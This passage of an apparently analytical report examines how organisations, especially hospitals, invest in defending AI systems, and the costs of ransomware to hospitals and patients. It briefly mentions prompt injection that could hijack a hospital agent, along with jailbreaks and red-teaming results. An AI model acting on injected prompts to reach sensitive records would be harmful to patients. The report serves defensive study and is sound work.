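The survey cannot show whether the attacks or the defences came first, because each person answered only once. Organisations may wait for an attack before they build defences, but those with good incident procedures are also more likely to notice an attack. Even if the attack came first, spending more afterwards could be a sensible response to new information about the threat.

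The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing evasion was that no attacker could reach the data the model reads (11 replies). In seven replies, respondents doubted that anyone would want to try. These are good reasons not to defend a program that forecasts sales from a company's own accounts, but the first does not apply to a public chatbot, which reads whatever visitors type.

### Why model builders had no defences

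Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, investigated why so few people build defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. The job advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, researchers' term for attacks on models and defences against them. Only one had built a defence, only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks, and none monitored their models for attacks.

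Part of the problem was that participants knew little about attacks on models. They learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included such attacks. Company security courses taught them to choose good passwords and spot fraudulent emails. Three had come across attacks on models at university, but none of them could describe a defence.

Some people who had considered the risk misunderstood it. One participant, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to fool the models, though carefully chosen queries could be enough. A manager in banking expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a dishonest client with ordinary access might extract private data by asking questions. These two cases are the clearest signs of misjudgement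 in the early studies, because both people had reached a conclusion about the danger and had the facts wrong.

Knowing about an attack does little good if nobody is responsible for defending against it. "It's not my problem, actually," said one engineer, who thought it was the security programmer's. Others named the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. The security team was often no help, because it rarely met the people who built the models. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the security team. Training would not solve this unless the employer also put someone in charge of defence.

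Defending models also brought little reward. Participants had short deadlines, and some defences make a model less accurate. One participant said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money. Clients seldom asked for protection against attacks on models. They did ask for other kinds of security, and got them. One participant had taken courses "to convince the big clients" that the company cared about data privacy. As far as Mink and colleagues knew, no equivalent certificate existed for defending models, so clients could not insist on one.

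The lack of reward is harder to interpret than the lack of knowledge. Clients may not have asked for defences because they misjudged the risk, because the harm would fall on others, or because the threat was low. Mink and colleagues start from the view that organisations protect themselves too little, but several of their participants worked on systems that forecast sales or estimated property values, and some of these may have needed no special defence. Freelancers may also not know what a client's own security staff do. The interviews show how defences fail to get built, but not how often this is a mistake.

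In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, published in February 2026, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had found security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The team found no evidence that company policies dealt properly with attacks on models. People with a background in security worried more about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. These results agree with the earlier interviews, but a ten-minute questionnaire with 12 respondents is very weak evidence of how companies in general behave in 2026.

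### How health organisations control their use of AI

Newer and larger surveys cover hospitals. The Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS, 2025) surveyed 273 people responsible for cybersecurity in health care in November and December 2024. Half worked for healthcare providers and 18% for vendors, and most of the others were consultants or worked in government. Some 81% said their organisation allowed the use of AI. Thirty-five percent reported using it in clinical services such as diagnosis, and 21% in dealing with patients. The table gives their answers about controls.

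| Does your organisation have this for AI? | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process for approving new tools | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Active monitoring of its use | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| A written policy on acceptable use | 42% | 48% | 10% |

Sixteen per cent of respondents said that their organisation bans AI, and such an organisation has little need for an approval process. Even if all of these respondents are among the 42% without a process, that leaves 26% with neither a process nor a ban.

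These controls mainly govern what staff do with AI. A hospital could approve a chatbot after reviewing its price and privacy terms, without anyone trying to jailbreak it. Approval is still a useful first step, because a hospital cannot restrict a chatbot's access to patient records if it doesn't know the chatbot is there. The survey also covers security budgets, but not how much is spent on protecting AI.

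The monitoring figures are more relevant to whether a hospital would notice an attack. Most of these organisations either did not monitor their AI or employed a security specialist who did not know whether they did. Most respondents (65%) reported no incidents of staff misusing AI, whether carelessly or on purpose, but HIMSS thinks many organisations probably lack the monitoring to detect them.

### Checks and adoption in 2026

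The best evidence of improvement comes from the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Accenture. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% of organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% did so only once. Roughly a third had no process for checking a tool's security before deploying it.

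A rise of 27 percentage points in a year probably reflects some real change, but its exact size is uncertain. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the sample as 804 senior executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries, so it was not limited to companies that use AI. An "assessment" could mean anything from a form the vendor fills in to weeks of red-teaming, and a single check may not cover the next version of the model.

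Health organisations have begun to use agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article from October, reports a survey for the security company Imprivata of 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy at health organisations. Agents were already in production at 28% of the organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Most respondents (88%) expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy.

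In the same survey, 72% of officials said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department, which does not mean that 72% of the tools lacked approval. This finding is compatible with the World Economic Forum's figures, because an organisation can have an approval process that its staff ignore. For example, a hospital might vet AI tools carefully while half its doctors use tools that never went through the process.

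In 2024 an automated note-taker made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario, Canada, through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This was not an attack, but experts told Bettelheim that an outsider might take over an agent by injecting prompts, then have it look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. An approval process would give the hospital a chance to limit the agent's access beforehand.

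Some health organisations doubt that they could recover if an AI agent exposed an administrator's login details. The security company Semperis commissioned a survey of 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. According to TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*, only 27% of the health care respondents were confident that they could fully regain control after such an exposure. The survey also found that 75% expected AI-driven attacks on the systems that manage logins, but that figure is about criminals using AI, not about attacks on the hospital's own AI.

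### Who paid for the surveys

Security vendors paid for several of the recent surveys. Imprivata and Semperis sell products that control who can log in to what, as does Okta, which published its own survey of executives and office workers. Pentera, which surveyed 300 senior security officers in the United States, sells security testing. Each vendor found a shortage of roughly what it sells. The numbers may still be accurate, but a vendor chooses the questions and has little reason to publish reassuring answers. The World Economic Forum's co-author, Accenture, also sells security services. The early academic studies do not have this problem, though Microsoft, whose staff carried out the 2020 interviews, sells cloud computing and security software.

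Survey respondents can make their organisations look safer than they are. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, while 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval. Executives who answer honestly may therefore be describing the rules rather than what people do. Respondents who sincerely worry about attacks may also not understand them well. Grosse and colleagues included in their questionnaire a made-up attack that supposedly deleted a model before it was trained. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

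Organisations can also under-report their defences. Someone who builds models may not know about protection that another department provides. A hospital that reports no defences may still benefit from the developer's training of the model and the vendor's filters without having paid for them separately.

Stated budgets are also a poor guide to how well an organisation defends its AI. Limiting a chatbot's permissions may not appear in the accounts, and a large budget for "AI security" might go on software that uses AI to catch ordinary hackers but does nothing to stop a jailbreak.

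Survey answers about AI defences are hard to interpret, as Pentera's results show. Three-quarters of the security officers relied on older controls to protect their AI, and only 11% had tools designed for the purpose, according to a summary in The Hacker News by Ryan Dory, who works for Pentera. The older controls include limits on access, so the lack of specialised tools does not mean that the other 89% had no protection. Half of the officers named a lack of expertise as a main obstacle, while 17% named budget.

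Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that organisations simply refuse to pay, but expertise costs money too. A defence contractor told Mink and colleagues that an adequate defence would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. An organisation with money for software but not for specialists could truthfully report a lack of either money or expertise.

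Public records of incidents would be a useful check on all these answers, but they are not yet good enough. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a standard way to classify AI security incidents, notes that there are still no practical standards for collecting them. The other way to check is to examine systems directly, which doesn't rely on organisations' own views of their security. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) covers 17 chatbot plug-ins used on more than 10,000 public websites and identifies a basic security failing in eight of the plug-ins, which 8,000 of the sites used.

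### Organisations that do test their systems

Some organisations take attacks on AI seriously. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues named Facebook as the first company with a team for red-teaming AI and described the practice as unexplored elsewhere. By January 2025 Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 of its own generative AI products, as its staff report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They recommend automation to cover more risks but consider human testers crucial, and do not expect the work of securing AI ever to be finished.

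This is strong evidence that a large company can test AI routinely, but weaker evidence that a hospital can. Microsoft can spread the cost of a test over many customers, and one embarrassing failure could hurt its sales everywhere. Neither is true of a hospital with a single chatbot. An organisation that has a red team must also work out how to run it. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming at organisations that develop generative AI, lists unclear procedures and limited collaboration between testers, subject experts and users among the unresolved problems.

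The defence contractor in the 2023 interviews was another exception. This participant was the only one with colleagues who specialised in machine learning security, and the only one who recalled being assigned a task that explicitly dealt with attacks on models. The participant explained that "we see it all the time", which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that organisations that had already experienced trouble had more defences. Even so, clients often did not ask for protection, and the contractor's team had to convince data suppliers that the attacks were real.

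An organisation's size alone does not reliably predict how it deals with attacks on AI. Large organisations were more willing to assign staff in 2020, but company size did not predict the number of protective measures in Grosse and colleagues' survey or respondents' knowledge in Boenisch and colleagues' survey. The industry may matter more. In Grosse and colleagues' sample, people at IT security companies took several attacks, including evasion, more seriously than other respondents did. The 18 respondents in health care were no more concerned than others about membership inference, an attack that can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, even though health records are among the most sensitive data.

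Banks ought to be another exception, since Raff and colleagues count them among the companies that may need robust models, but these studies show little sign that banks had acted to protect theirs. One bank told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so.

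## Hospital security budgets and who bears the cost of ransomware

Few organisations have used AI agents long enough to show how much attacks on those agents cost. Hospitals have a longer record with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. Researchers have measured how these attacks affected hospitals' income and patients, and their results can be used to estimate whether a hospital that considers only its own losses has good reason to spend more on security.

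### How much hospitals spend

Health organisations have traditionally spent 6% or less of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, according to HIMSS. Its survey of 273 people in late 2024 covered budgets and AI. The table groups the answers for that year and four earlier ones.

| Share of IT budget spent on security | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% or less | 35% | 43% | 41% | 26% | 27% |
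| 7–10% | 11% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| More than 10% | 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 16% |
| No fixed share | 26% | 23% | 24% | 19% | 20% |
| Don't know | 18% | 18% | 10% | 19% | 23% |

Among respondents who gave a percentage, the proportion reporting more than 6% rose from 27% in 2020 to 58% in 2023, then slipped to 53% in 2024. So the traditional figure is going out of date, although only half of the 2024 respondents worked for healthcare providers. The 20% with no fixed share do spend money on security, but decide the amount as needs arise. Executives generally knew their organisation's percentage, while less senior security staff often did not.

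Financial firms seem to spend a larger share of their IT budgets on security. A 2020 survey by the consultancy Deloitte and FS-ISAC, a group that financial firms use to share information about threats, found an average of about 11%. In the HIMSS survey for the same year, only 6% of respondents reported more than 10%. The comparison is rough because the percentage depends on what else is in the IT budget. A hospital that buys an expensive records system lowers its percentage without cutting security.

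### Why hospitals find it hard to spend more

Most hospitals have little money to spare. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 working paper on ransomware by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, notes that most hospitals' profit margins are in the low single digits. The average American general hospital had revenue of $228 million in 2019, so on a margin of 2% it would keep about $4.6 million. An extra $500,000 for security would take more than a tenth of that, and could instead pay for several nurses, whose work patients would notice at once. About 30% of general hospitals made no profit that year, according to figures in McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*.

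Old equipment makes hospitals more expensive to secure. EconoFact's *The Cybersecurity Threat Ailing Healthcare* (2024) explains that hospitals often keep outdated software because newer versions may not work with the machines they use to treat patients. Before installing a security update that a shop could usually install overnight, a hospital may have to replace a scanner, or disconnect it from the network and find another way to move the images.

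Security measures can also slow down care. A nurse who has to log in again at every computer has less time for patients, and in an emergency the delay may matter. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann found in a 2019 study that care for heart-attack patients got worse at hospitals after data breaches, and suggested that the hospitals' own remedies were the cause. This is plausible because a typical breach exposes records without shutting anything down, but hospitals that suffer breaches may have other problems that make their care worse. If the remedies are to blame, a hospital that hesitates to add a log-in step is weighing one risk to patients against another.

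Some hospitals buy security products mostly to look responsible. In a 2017 study of American hospitals, Angst and colleagues called this symbolic adoption and distinguished it from substantive adoption, in which a hospital makes the products part of daily work. They found that having more security products did not by itself reduce breaches. For example, a hospital can own a program that flags suspicious log-ins but employ no one to read the alerts.

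A reputation for good technology does not seem to protect hospitals either. McGlave and colleagues found that 31.3% of hospitals attacked with ransomware had "Most Wired" status, an industry award for digital sophistication, compared with 33.2% of other hospitals. The award covers much more than security, so this is weak evidence about security spending. The researchers also could not observe failed attacks, so if criminals try harder to breach rich, sophisticated hospitals, good defences could be stopping many attacks without making those hospitals look safer in the data.

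### Spending after the Change Healthcare attack

In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which supplies billing software, left hospitals unable to file insurance claims and cost them billions of dollars, according to EconoFact. At the end of that year, 55% of the HIMSS respondents whose organisations had a specific security allocation expected it to rise in 2025, and 4% expected a cut. A similar share of all respondents (52%) expected the whole IT budget to rise, so security was probably not being favoured much over other IT spending, despite the hospitals' losses. Those who expected more money for security most often expected it to improve their tools (57%) and least often their staffing (31%).

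The share of organisations spending more than 10% of the IT budget on security fell from 21% to 16% between 2023 and 2024, though in a survey of this size that could easily be chance. The survey shows no surge in spending after the attack, and HIMSS ran it too early to show whether hospitals lost interest later. Political urgency seems to have faded, since the proposed federal security rule for hospitals has slipped to July 2027 (Paubox, *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*).

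Hospitals also had limited reason to improve their own defences in response. The criminals had attacked a supplier, so a hospital with excellent security could lose its billing system as easily as one with none. The losses left hospitals with less money to upgrade their computers.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The most thorough study of how ransomware affects patients is Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), the final version of the 2023 working paper, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The researchers had built a database of 374 attacks on healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021, using a security company's records, news coverage and the reports that American healthcare providers must file after data breaches. Of these attacks, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the database to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance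 programme that mainly covers people over 65.

In the first week of an attack, the number of Medicare patients fell by 17–24%, depending on the part of the hospital, and recovered within three weeks. Revenue fell further, by 19–41% in the working paper, because hospitals could not provide some services. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance.

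Deaths are harder to study, because a hospital under attack sends some patients elsewhere, and those who remain may be sicker or healthier than usual. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. They compared them with patients who entered the same hospital in the previous five weeks and whose stay ended before the attack.

On its own, that comparison would exaggerate the harm. The sickest patients stay longest, so the people in a hospital on any given day are more likely to die than those who have already left. To remove this difference, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted the result:

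effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀).

*A* is the death rate at attacked hospitals and *C* is the rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients in hospital when the attack began, and the subscript 0 marks those whose stay had ended. The researchers also adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and type of treatment.

The researchers used two sets of comparison hospitals. The first set was in the same state as the attacked hospital but in a different region, which excluded neighbours that might be taking in extra patients. The second set was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. These hospitals are likely to share whatever makes a hospital an attractive target, and the researchers found no hospital characteristics that predicted when an attack would come.

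| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths in hospital (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Same state | 0.77 | 20.7% |
| 2023 | Attacked later | 1.23 | 36.0% |
| 2026 | Same state, matched | 1.27 | 34% |
| 2026 | Attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

In the working paper, the result depended a good deal on the comparison group, and the lower estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). The published estimates are close together and both significant, probably mainly because the researchers now selected, from hospitals in the same state, those that resembled the victims. The average attacked hospital had 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019, compared with 2,775 at the matched hospitals and 2,275 at all the candidate hospitals, according to the appendix by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay.

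The estimates also hold up fairly well without the two largest attacks, at 1.15 and 1.26 points, but they remain imprecise. The standard error for the first published estimate implies a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or an 11% to 57% increase in deaths.

More disruptive attacks seem to do more harm, as one would expect if the attacks caused the deaths. In the working paper, deaths in hospital rose by 36–55% in the 31 attacks where, according to news reports, hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care. Across all attacks, deaths in hospital rose by 62–73% among Black patients.

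Short attacks may do much less harm. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 British hospitals, but it was stopped within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, but detected no difference in deaths.

### Why the 30-day death rate matters

The working paper found no significant rise in deaths within 30 days. The death rate rose by only 0.17 percentage points with one comparison group and 0.29 with the other, from about 6%. If ransomware kills people who would otherwise have recovered, this rate should also go up.

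One explanation is that the attacks mostly changed where people died. Suppose a dying patient would normally have gone home or to a hospice, but the attack delayed the paperwork and she died in hospital two days later. The attack would have harmed her without causing her death, so it would raise the number of deaths in hospital but not the number of deaths within 30 days.

The other explanation is chance. The 95% ranges for the 30-day estimates reach about 1.2 and 1.35 points, so the data are also compatible with all the extra patients who died in hospital otherwise surviving that month. The working paper is inconsistent about whether the 30 days run from admission or discharge, which makes the result harder to interpret. The appendix to the published version gives estimates only for deaths in hospital, so it does not settle the matter.

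Neprash and her co-authors estimate that the attacks caused 69–76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month (reported in Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*). An earlier version of the estimate was 42–67 deaths, according to Paubox. Both ranges are too high if the attacks mostly changed where people died, but they leave out everyone without traditional Medicare, including most younger patients.

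### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital turns patients away, other hospitals have to treat them. In May 2021 a ransomware attack disrupted a health system in San Diego for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared the four weeks before, during and after the attack at two nearby emergency departments. The paper did not name the victim, but Michigan Public (2023) identified it from the time and place as Scripps Health.

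Daily visits to the two departments rose by 15% during the attack, and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The median wait for a treatment room went from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left before seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, although the departments scanned and treated stroke patients as quickly as before.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the increase may have happened without the attack. Daily visits were still 10% higher in the four weeks after the attack than before it. Ambulance numbers fell back sharply once the attack was over, which makes the attack a much more convincing explanation for their rise.

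*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function in the month before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 in the month after. Longer ambulance journeys or overworked staff could explain this, but Pham and colleagues did not have complete records of journey times. With so few patients, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Two more good recoveries during the attack would have raised the rate from 4.5% to 14%.

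Larger studies have found crowding at nearby hospitals but have not found more deaths. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, studied eight attacks in California between 2014 and 2020. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals were up by just over 7% in the third week, while admissions did not change significantly (Fierce Healthcare, *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*, 2024). In national Medicare data, Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, but they could not rule out a rise of up to 0.9 percentage points at the nearest ones. They also did not analyse cardiac arrests separately, where a few minutes' delay can be fatal.

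The burden on neighbouring hospitals is an externality. A hospital setting its security budget has no financial reason to consider how long patients will wait in another hospital's emergency department. These effects are widespread. Fewer than 4% of general hospitals suffered an attack between 2016 and 2021, but nearly a quarter of regional hospital markets contained one that did.

### What a hospital can expect to lose

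Estimating a hospital's expected loss from ransomware starts with the chance of an attack. McGlave and colleagues count 163 attacked hospitals out of 4,531 over six years, which is 3.6% (their paper gives 3.7%), or 0.6% a year.

The 2023 working paper estimates that a ransomware attack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in lost revenue, or 0.66% of a year's revenue. It splits the average hospital's weekly revenue of $4.4 million into inpatient, outpatient and emergency care, then applies the drop in Medicare revenue to each part for the first weeks of an attack. This assumes that income from private insurers falls in the same way as income from Medicare.

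The expected loss is then 0.6% of $1.5 million, or about $9,000 a year, which is tiny for a hospital with revenue of $228 million. If the hospital spent 4% of its revenue on IT (an assumed figure) and 6% of that on security, its security budget would be about $550,000 a year.

The $9,000 is the loss that remains with hospitals' existing defences. Attacks might be far more common without those defences, so the figure does not show that the $550,000 is wasted. But even perfect protection against ransomware would save the average hospital only another $9,000 a year in lost revenue. Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule cannot be applied to this figure, because the rule concerns the expected loss before any extra spending.

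The expected loss is much higher if one uses the loss at Scripps, where the attack cost the company over $112 million, according to *Ransomware attacks on US healthcare organizations cost $20.8bn in 2020* (2022). Divided among five hospitals, this is $22.4 million each, and the expected loss is $134,000 a year. Dameff and colleagues count only four hospitals, which would make it $168,000. Either way, it is roughly $150,000, more than 15 times the first estimate.

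Scripps was probably unlucky. Dameff and colleagues also mention an attack in September 2020 that cost another health system $67 million. It affected more than 200 facilities, so the average loss was about $335,000 each. But many of these must have been smaller than a general hospital, because no attack in the Minnesota researchers' database affected more than 22 general hospitals. Divided among 22 hospitals, the loss would be about $3 million each, which is much closer to the average estimate than to the estimate for Scripps.

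Attacks have also become more common since 2021. Reported attacks on American hospital systems nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, according to EconoFact. The research firm Comparitech recorded 445 attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2025, a figure quoted in *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack*. That is about seven times the average of 62 attacks a year on American healthcare providers of all kinds in the 2016–2021 database. The two counts may not be comparable, and Comparitech's may include other countries, so sevenfold is best treated as a high estimate. The table shows the expected loss per hospital per year.

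| Chance of an attack in a year | If an attack costs $1.5 million | If an attack costs $22.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (2016–2021 average) | $9,000 | $134,000 |
| 1.2% (twice as high) | $18,000 | $269,000 |
| 4.3% (seven times as high) | $64,000 | $959,000 |

The highest figure is over 100 times the lowest, so a hospital's finance director could justify either freezing the security budget or greatly increasing it.

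### Comparing the hospital's loss with the harm to patients

About 72 Medicare deaths over six years across 4,531 hospitals is roughly one death per hospital every 375 years. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, a round number similar to those American regulators use, the expected harm to Medicare patients is about $27,000 per hospital per year, three times the hospital's expected loss of revenue.

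Whether patients or hospitals bear more of the cost depends on the hospital's loss and the value placed on preventing a death. With an average loss of $1.5 million, patients bear more if preventing a death is worth more than about $3.4 million. If every attack cost as much as the one on Scripps, that threshold would be about $50 million, and hospitals would bear most of the measured cost. If attacks only brought some deaths forward by a few days, $10 million would be far too high a value for each of those deaths.

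Suppose that an extra $80,000 a year would halve a hospital's chance of an attack. (This figure is invented.) Whether the hospital should spend the money depends on which of the estimates is right:

- At the 2016–2021 rate, with an average loss, the hospital would save $4,500 a year and Medicare patients would be spared about $13,000 worth of harm. The spending is not worthwhile even for everyone combined, because the threat is too low.
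- If attacks are seven times as common, the hospital would save $32,000 and patients would be spared about $95,000 worth of harm. The spending is worthwhile, but not for the hospital, so here the externality leads to underinvestment.
- If attacks are seven times as common and cost as much as the one on Scripps, the hospital would save about $480,000. A hospital that still refused to spend the $80,000 would be making a mistake by its own standards.

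In the second case, hospitals would be judging their own losses correctly, so someone would have to pay them to improve their security or make them pay for the harm to others.

A hospital's lost revenue is also not entirely a loss to society. The working paper found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the displaced emergency patients and most of the inpatients, so they presumably received much of the revenue too. The second case therefore compares the $80,000 with the harm to patients alone. A hospital still has a reason to protect income that would otherwise go to competitors, so in this respect its own incentive to prevent an attack is stronger than society's.

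### What the calculation leaves out

The $1.5 million covers only lost revenue, not the cost of investigating the attack, rebuilding computers and paying lawyers. Those costs may be much of the reason Scripps lost so much more. The figure also excludes ransoms. Connecticut Public (2023) described a clinic whose attackers demanded $1.5 million and settled for $435,000 after a weekend of negotiation. Paying can be the cheapest choice for a single victim, but it gives criminals a reason to attack others. EconoFact cites American prosecutors' charges that hospitals paid one group more than $100 million.

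Stolen data is another omission. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) found that attacks on healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021 exposed the records of nearly 42 million patients. Some of the harm is hard to price, as when one group attacked a Pennsylvania hospital network and published photographs of breast cancer patients undressed for treatment.

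Death counts also exclude non-fatal harm to patients. Straw and colleagues collected 316 examples of harm during cyberattacks, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. The examples include interrupted radiotherapy, cancelled operations and patients unable to get their usual medicines. At hospitals affected by one attack, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. Anonymous posts are weak evidence about any particular case, but official records also have gaps. Some staff wrote that they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared for their jobs.

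The average also doesn't show how widely risk differs between hospitals. The figures from McGlave and colleagues imply that criminals attacked about 5% of urban hospitals over the six years but 2% of rural ones. The victims were also larger, with average revenue of $361 million, so a typical attack probably cost them about $2.4 million in revenue instead of $1.5 million. A small rural hospital is less likely to be attacked, but it has fewer IT staff and its patients have further to travel if it closes. It may also not survive a loss that a large hospital could absorb. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a $2.4 million project, led by Neprash, on the long-term effects on rural hospitals and others that serve poor patients.

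Better backups and log-in checks protect against ordinary data theft and equipment failure as well as ransomware, so a hospital may have good reason to buy them even if ransomware alone would not justify the cost. But if criminals who fail to get into one hospital move on to another, part of the first hospital's benefit may come at the second's expense.

The most important unknown is how much an extra dollar of security spending reduces the chance of an attack. The studies of ransomware measure what happens after criminals get in, and the budget surveys record what hospitals spend, but neither shows how spending affects risk. A hospital can therefore estimate what an attack would cost and still not know whether another $80,000 would halve the risk or have little effect, for example because nobody reads the new program's alerts.

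## Buyers who cannot judge security, and responsibility split among firms

A hospital that cannot tell how much a defence reduces its risk also cannot tell which of two chatbots is safer. The vendors usually know more about this than the hospital does, a gap that economists call an information asymmetry. It can keep secure products off the market even when buyers would pay for them. Security also suffers when the developer, the vendor and the hospital each leave the work to the others.

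### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) with the example of used cars. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer, while a bad one (a "lemon") is worth $4,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer. Half the cars are good, but only the owners know which. A buyer will pay at most $7,750, the average value of a car to a buyer. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and buyers who realise this offer no more than $4,500. With these numbers, good cars stay on the market only if they make up at least 85% of the total.

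Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that every software vendor claims its product is secure, and buyers have no good way to check. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for security, so vendors have little reason to supply it.

A software vendor, unlike a used-car seller, chooses the quality of its product. Suppose a medical chatbot costs a vendor $100,000 a year to provide, or $130,000 with good defences, and the defences would save a hospital $50,000 a year in expected losses. Paying the extra $30,000 for the secure version would leave the hospital $20,000 a year better off. But if the hospital cannot tell the two versions apart, a vendor that skips the defences can charge $30,000 less and win the contract. The hospital then underinvests even though it has estimated its losses correctly.

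Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help markets cope when buyers cannot judge quality. A vendor that trusted its defences could promise to pay for any damage from a jailbreak, which would be expensive for a vendor with a weak product. Independent certificates could help too, but Anderson warned that a vendor who pays for its own evaluation will look for the most lenient evaluator.

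### Why a passed test proves little

Anderson also used simple arithmetic to show why testing favours attackers. In round numbers, suppose a program has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one flaw. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1% of them, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found.

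Chatbots are similarly hard to test because people can phrase a request in endless ways. A single fix may block thousands of phrasings at once. But known attacks are a poor guide to new ones, as Anthropic found when it tested Fable 5.1 against attackers that could adapt.

A test result can also become outdated when the vendor switches to a new model or the developer changes a filter, and the hospital may not notice any difference in ordinary use. If a reliable test costs $15,000, it is worth buying once in the example above, because it secures a gain of $20,000. If the vendor updates the model every three months and each version needs a new test, testing would cost $60,000 a year and the hospital would do better to skip it.

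Developers' published tests only partly solve this problem. A hospital can read how often attacks succeed against Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but its chatbot also includes the vendor's instructions, filters and connections to other software. Anthropic's tests with and without a system prompt show how much the vendor's instructions can matter.

### Large buyers and testing

Large buyers can more easily find out whether a product is secure. If each hospital in a group of 20 would gain $20,000 from choosing the secure chatbot, the group could spend up to $400,000 on red-teaming without losing money. It could also refuse to sign until the vendor shared its own test results. On this view, information asymmetry is mainly a problem for small deployers, and even they benefit from large buyers' checks if the vendor sells everyone the same product.

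There isn't much evidence that large buyers do this. The security assessments that the World Economic Forum counted may be only questionnaires, and clients seldom asked the people Mink and colleagues interviewed for this kind of protection. Microsoft red-teams its own products, which is useful to customers who trust Microsoft but does not help them compare it with other sellers.

Buyers also have a reason to wait for each other to test a product. If 100 hospitals use the same chatbot, a security test worth $20,000 to each is worth $2 million to all of them together. But each would prefer another hospital to pay for it and publish the results.

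### Free riding on other people's security

Free riding means relying on someone else to pay for something that benefits everyone. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases, in which security depends on everyone's total effort, on the party that does least, or on the party that does most. If villagers build a flood wall together to a common height, that height depends on their total effort. If each family builds its own stretch, the village floods when water rises above the lowest one. If several families build separate walls, one behind the other, only the highest wall matters.

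The Gordon-Loeb formula from the earlier worked example can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a hospital could lose $1 million from attacks on its chatbot, and the vendor could lose $5 million because other customers would leave. Acting alone, the hospital would spend about $43,000 on security and the vendor about $121,000. The table shows what happens when their security is shared.

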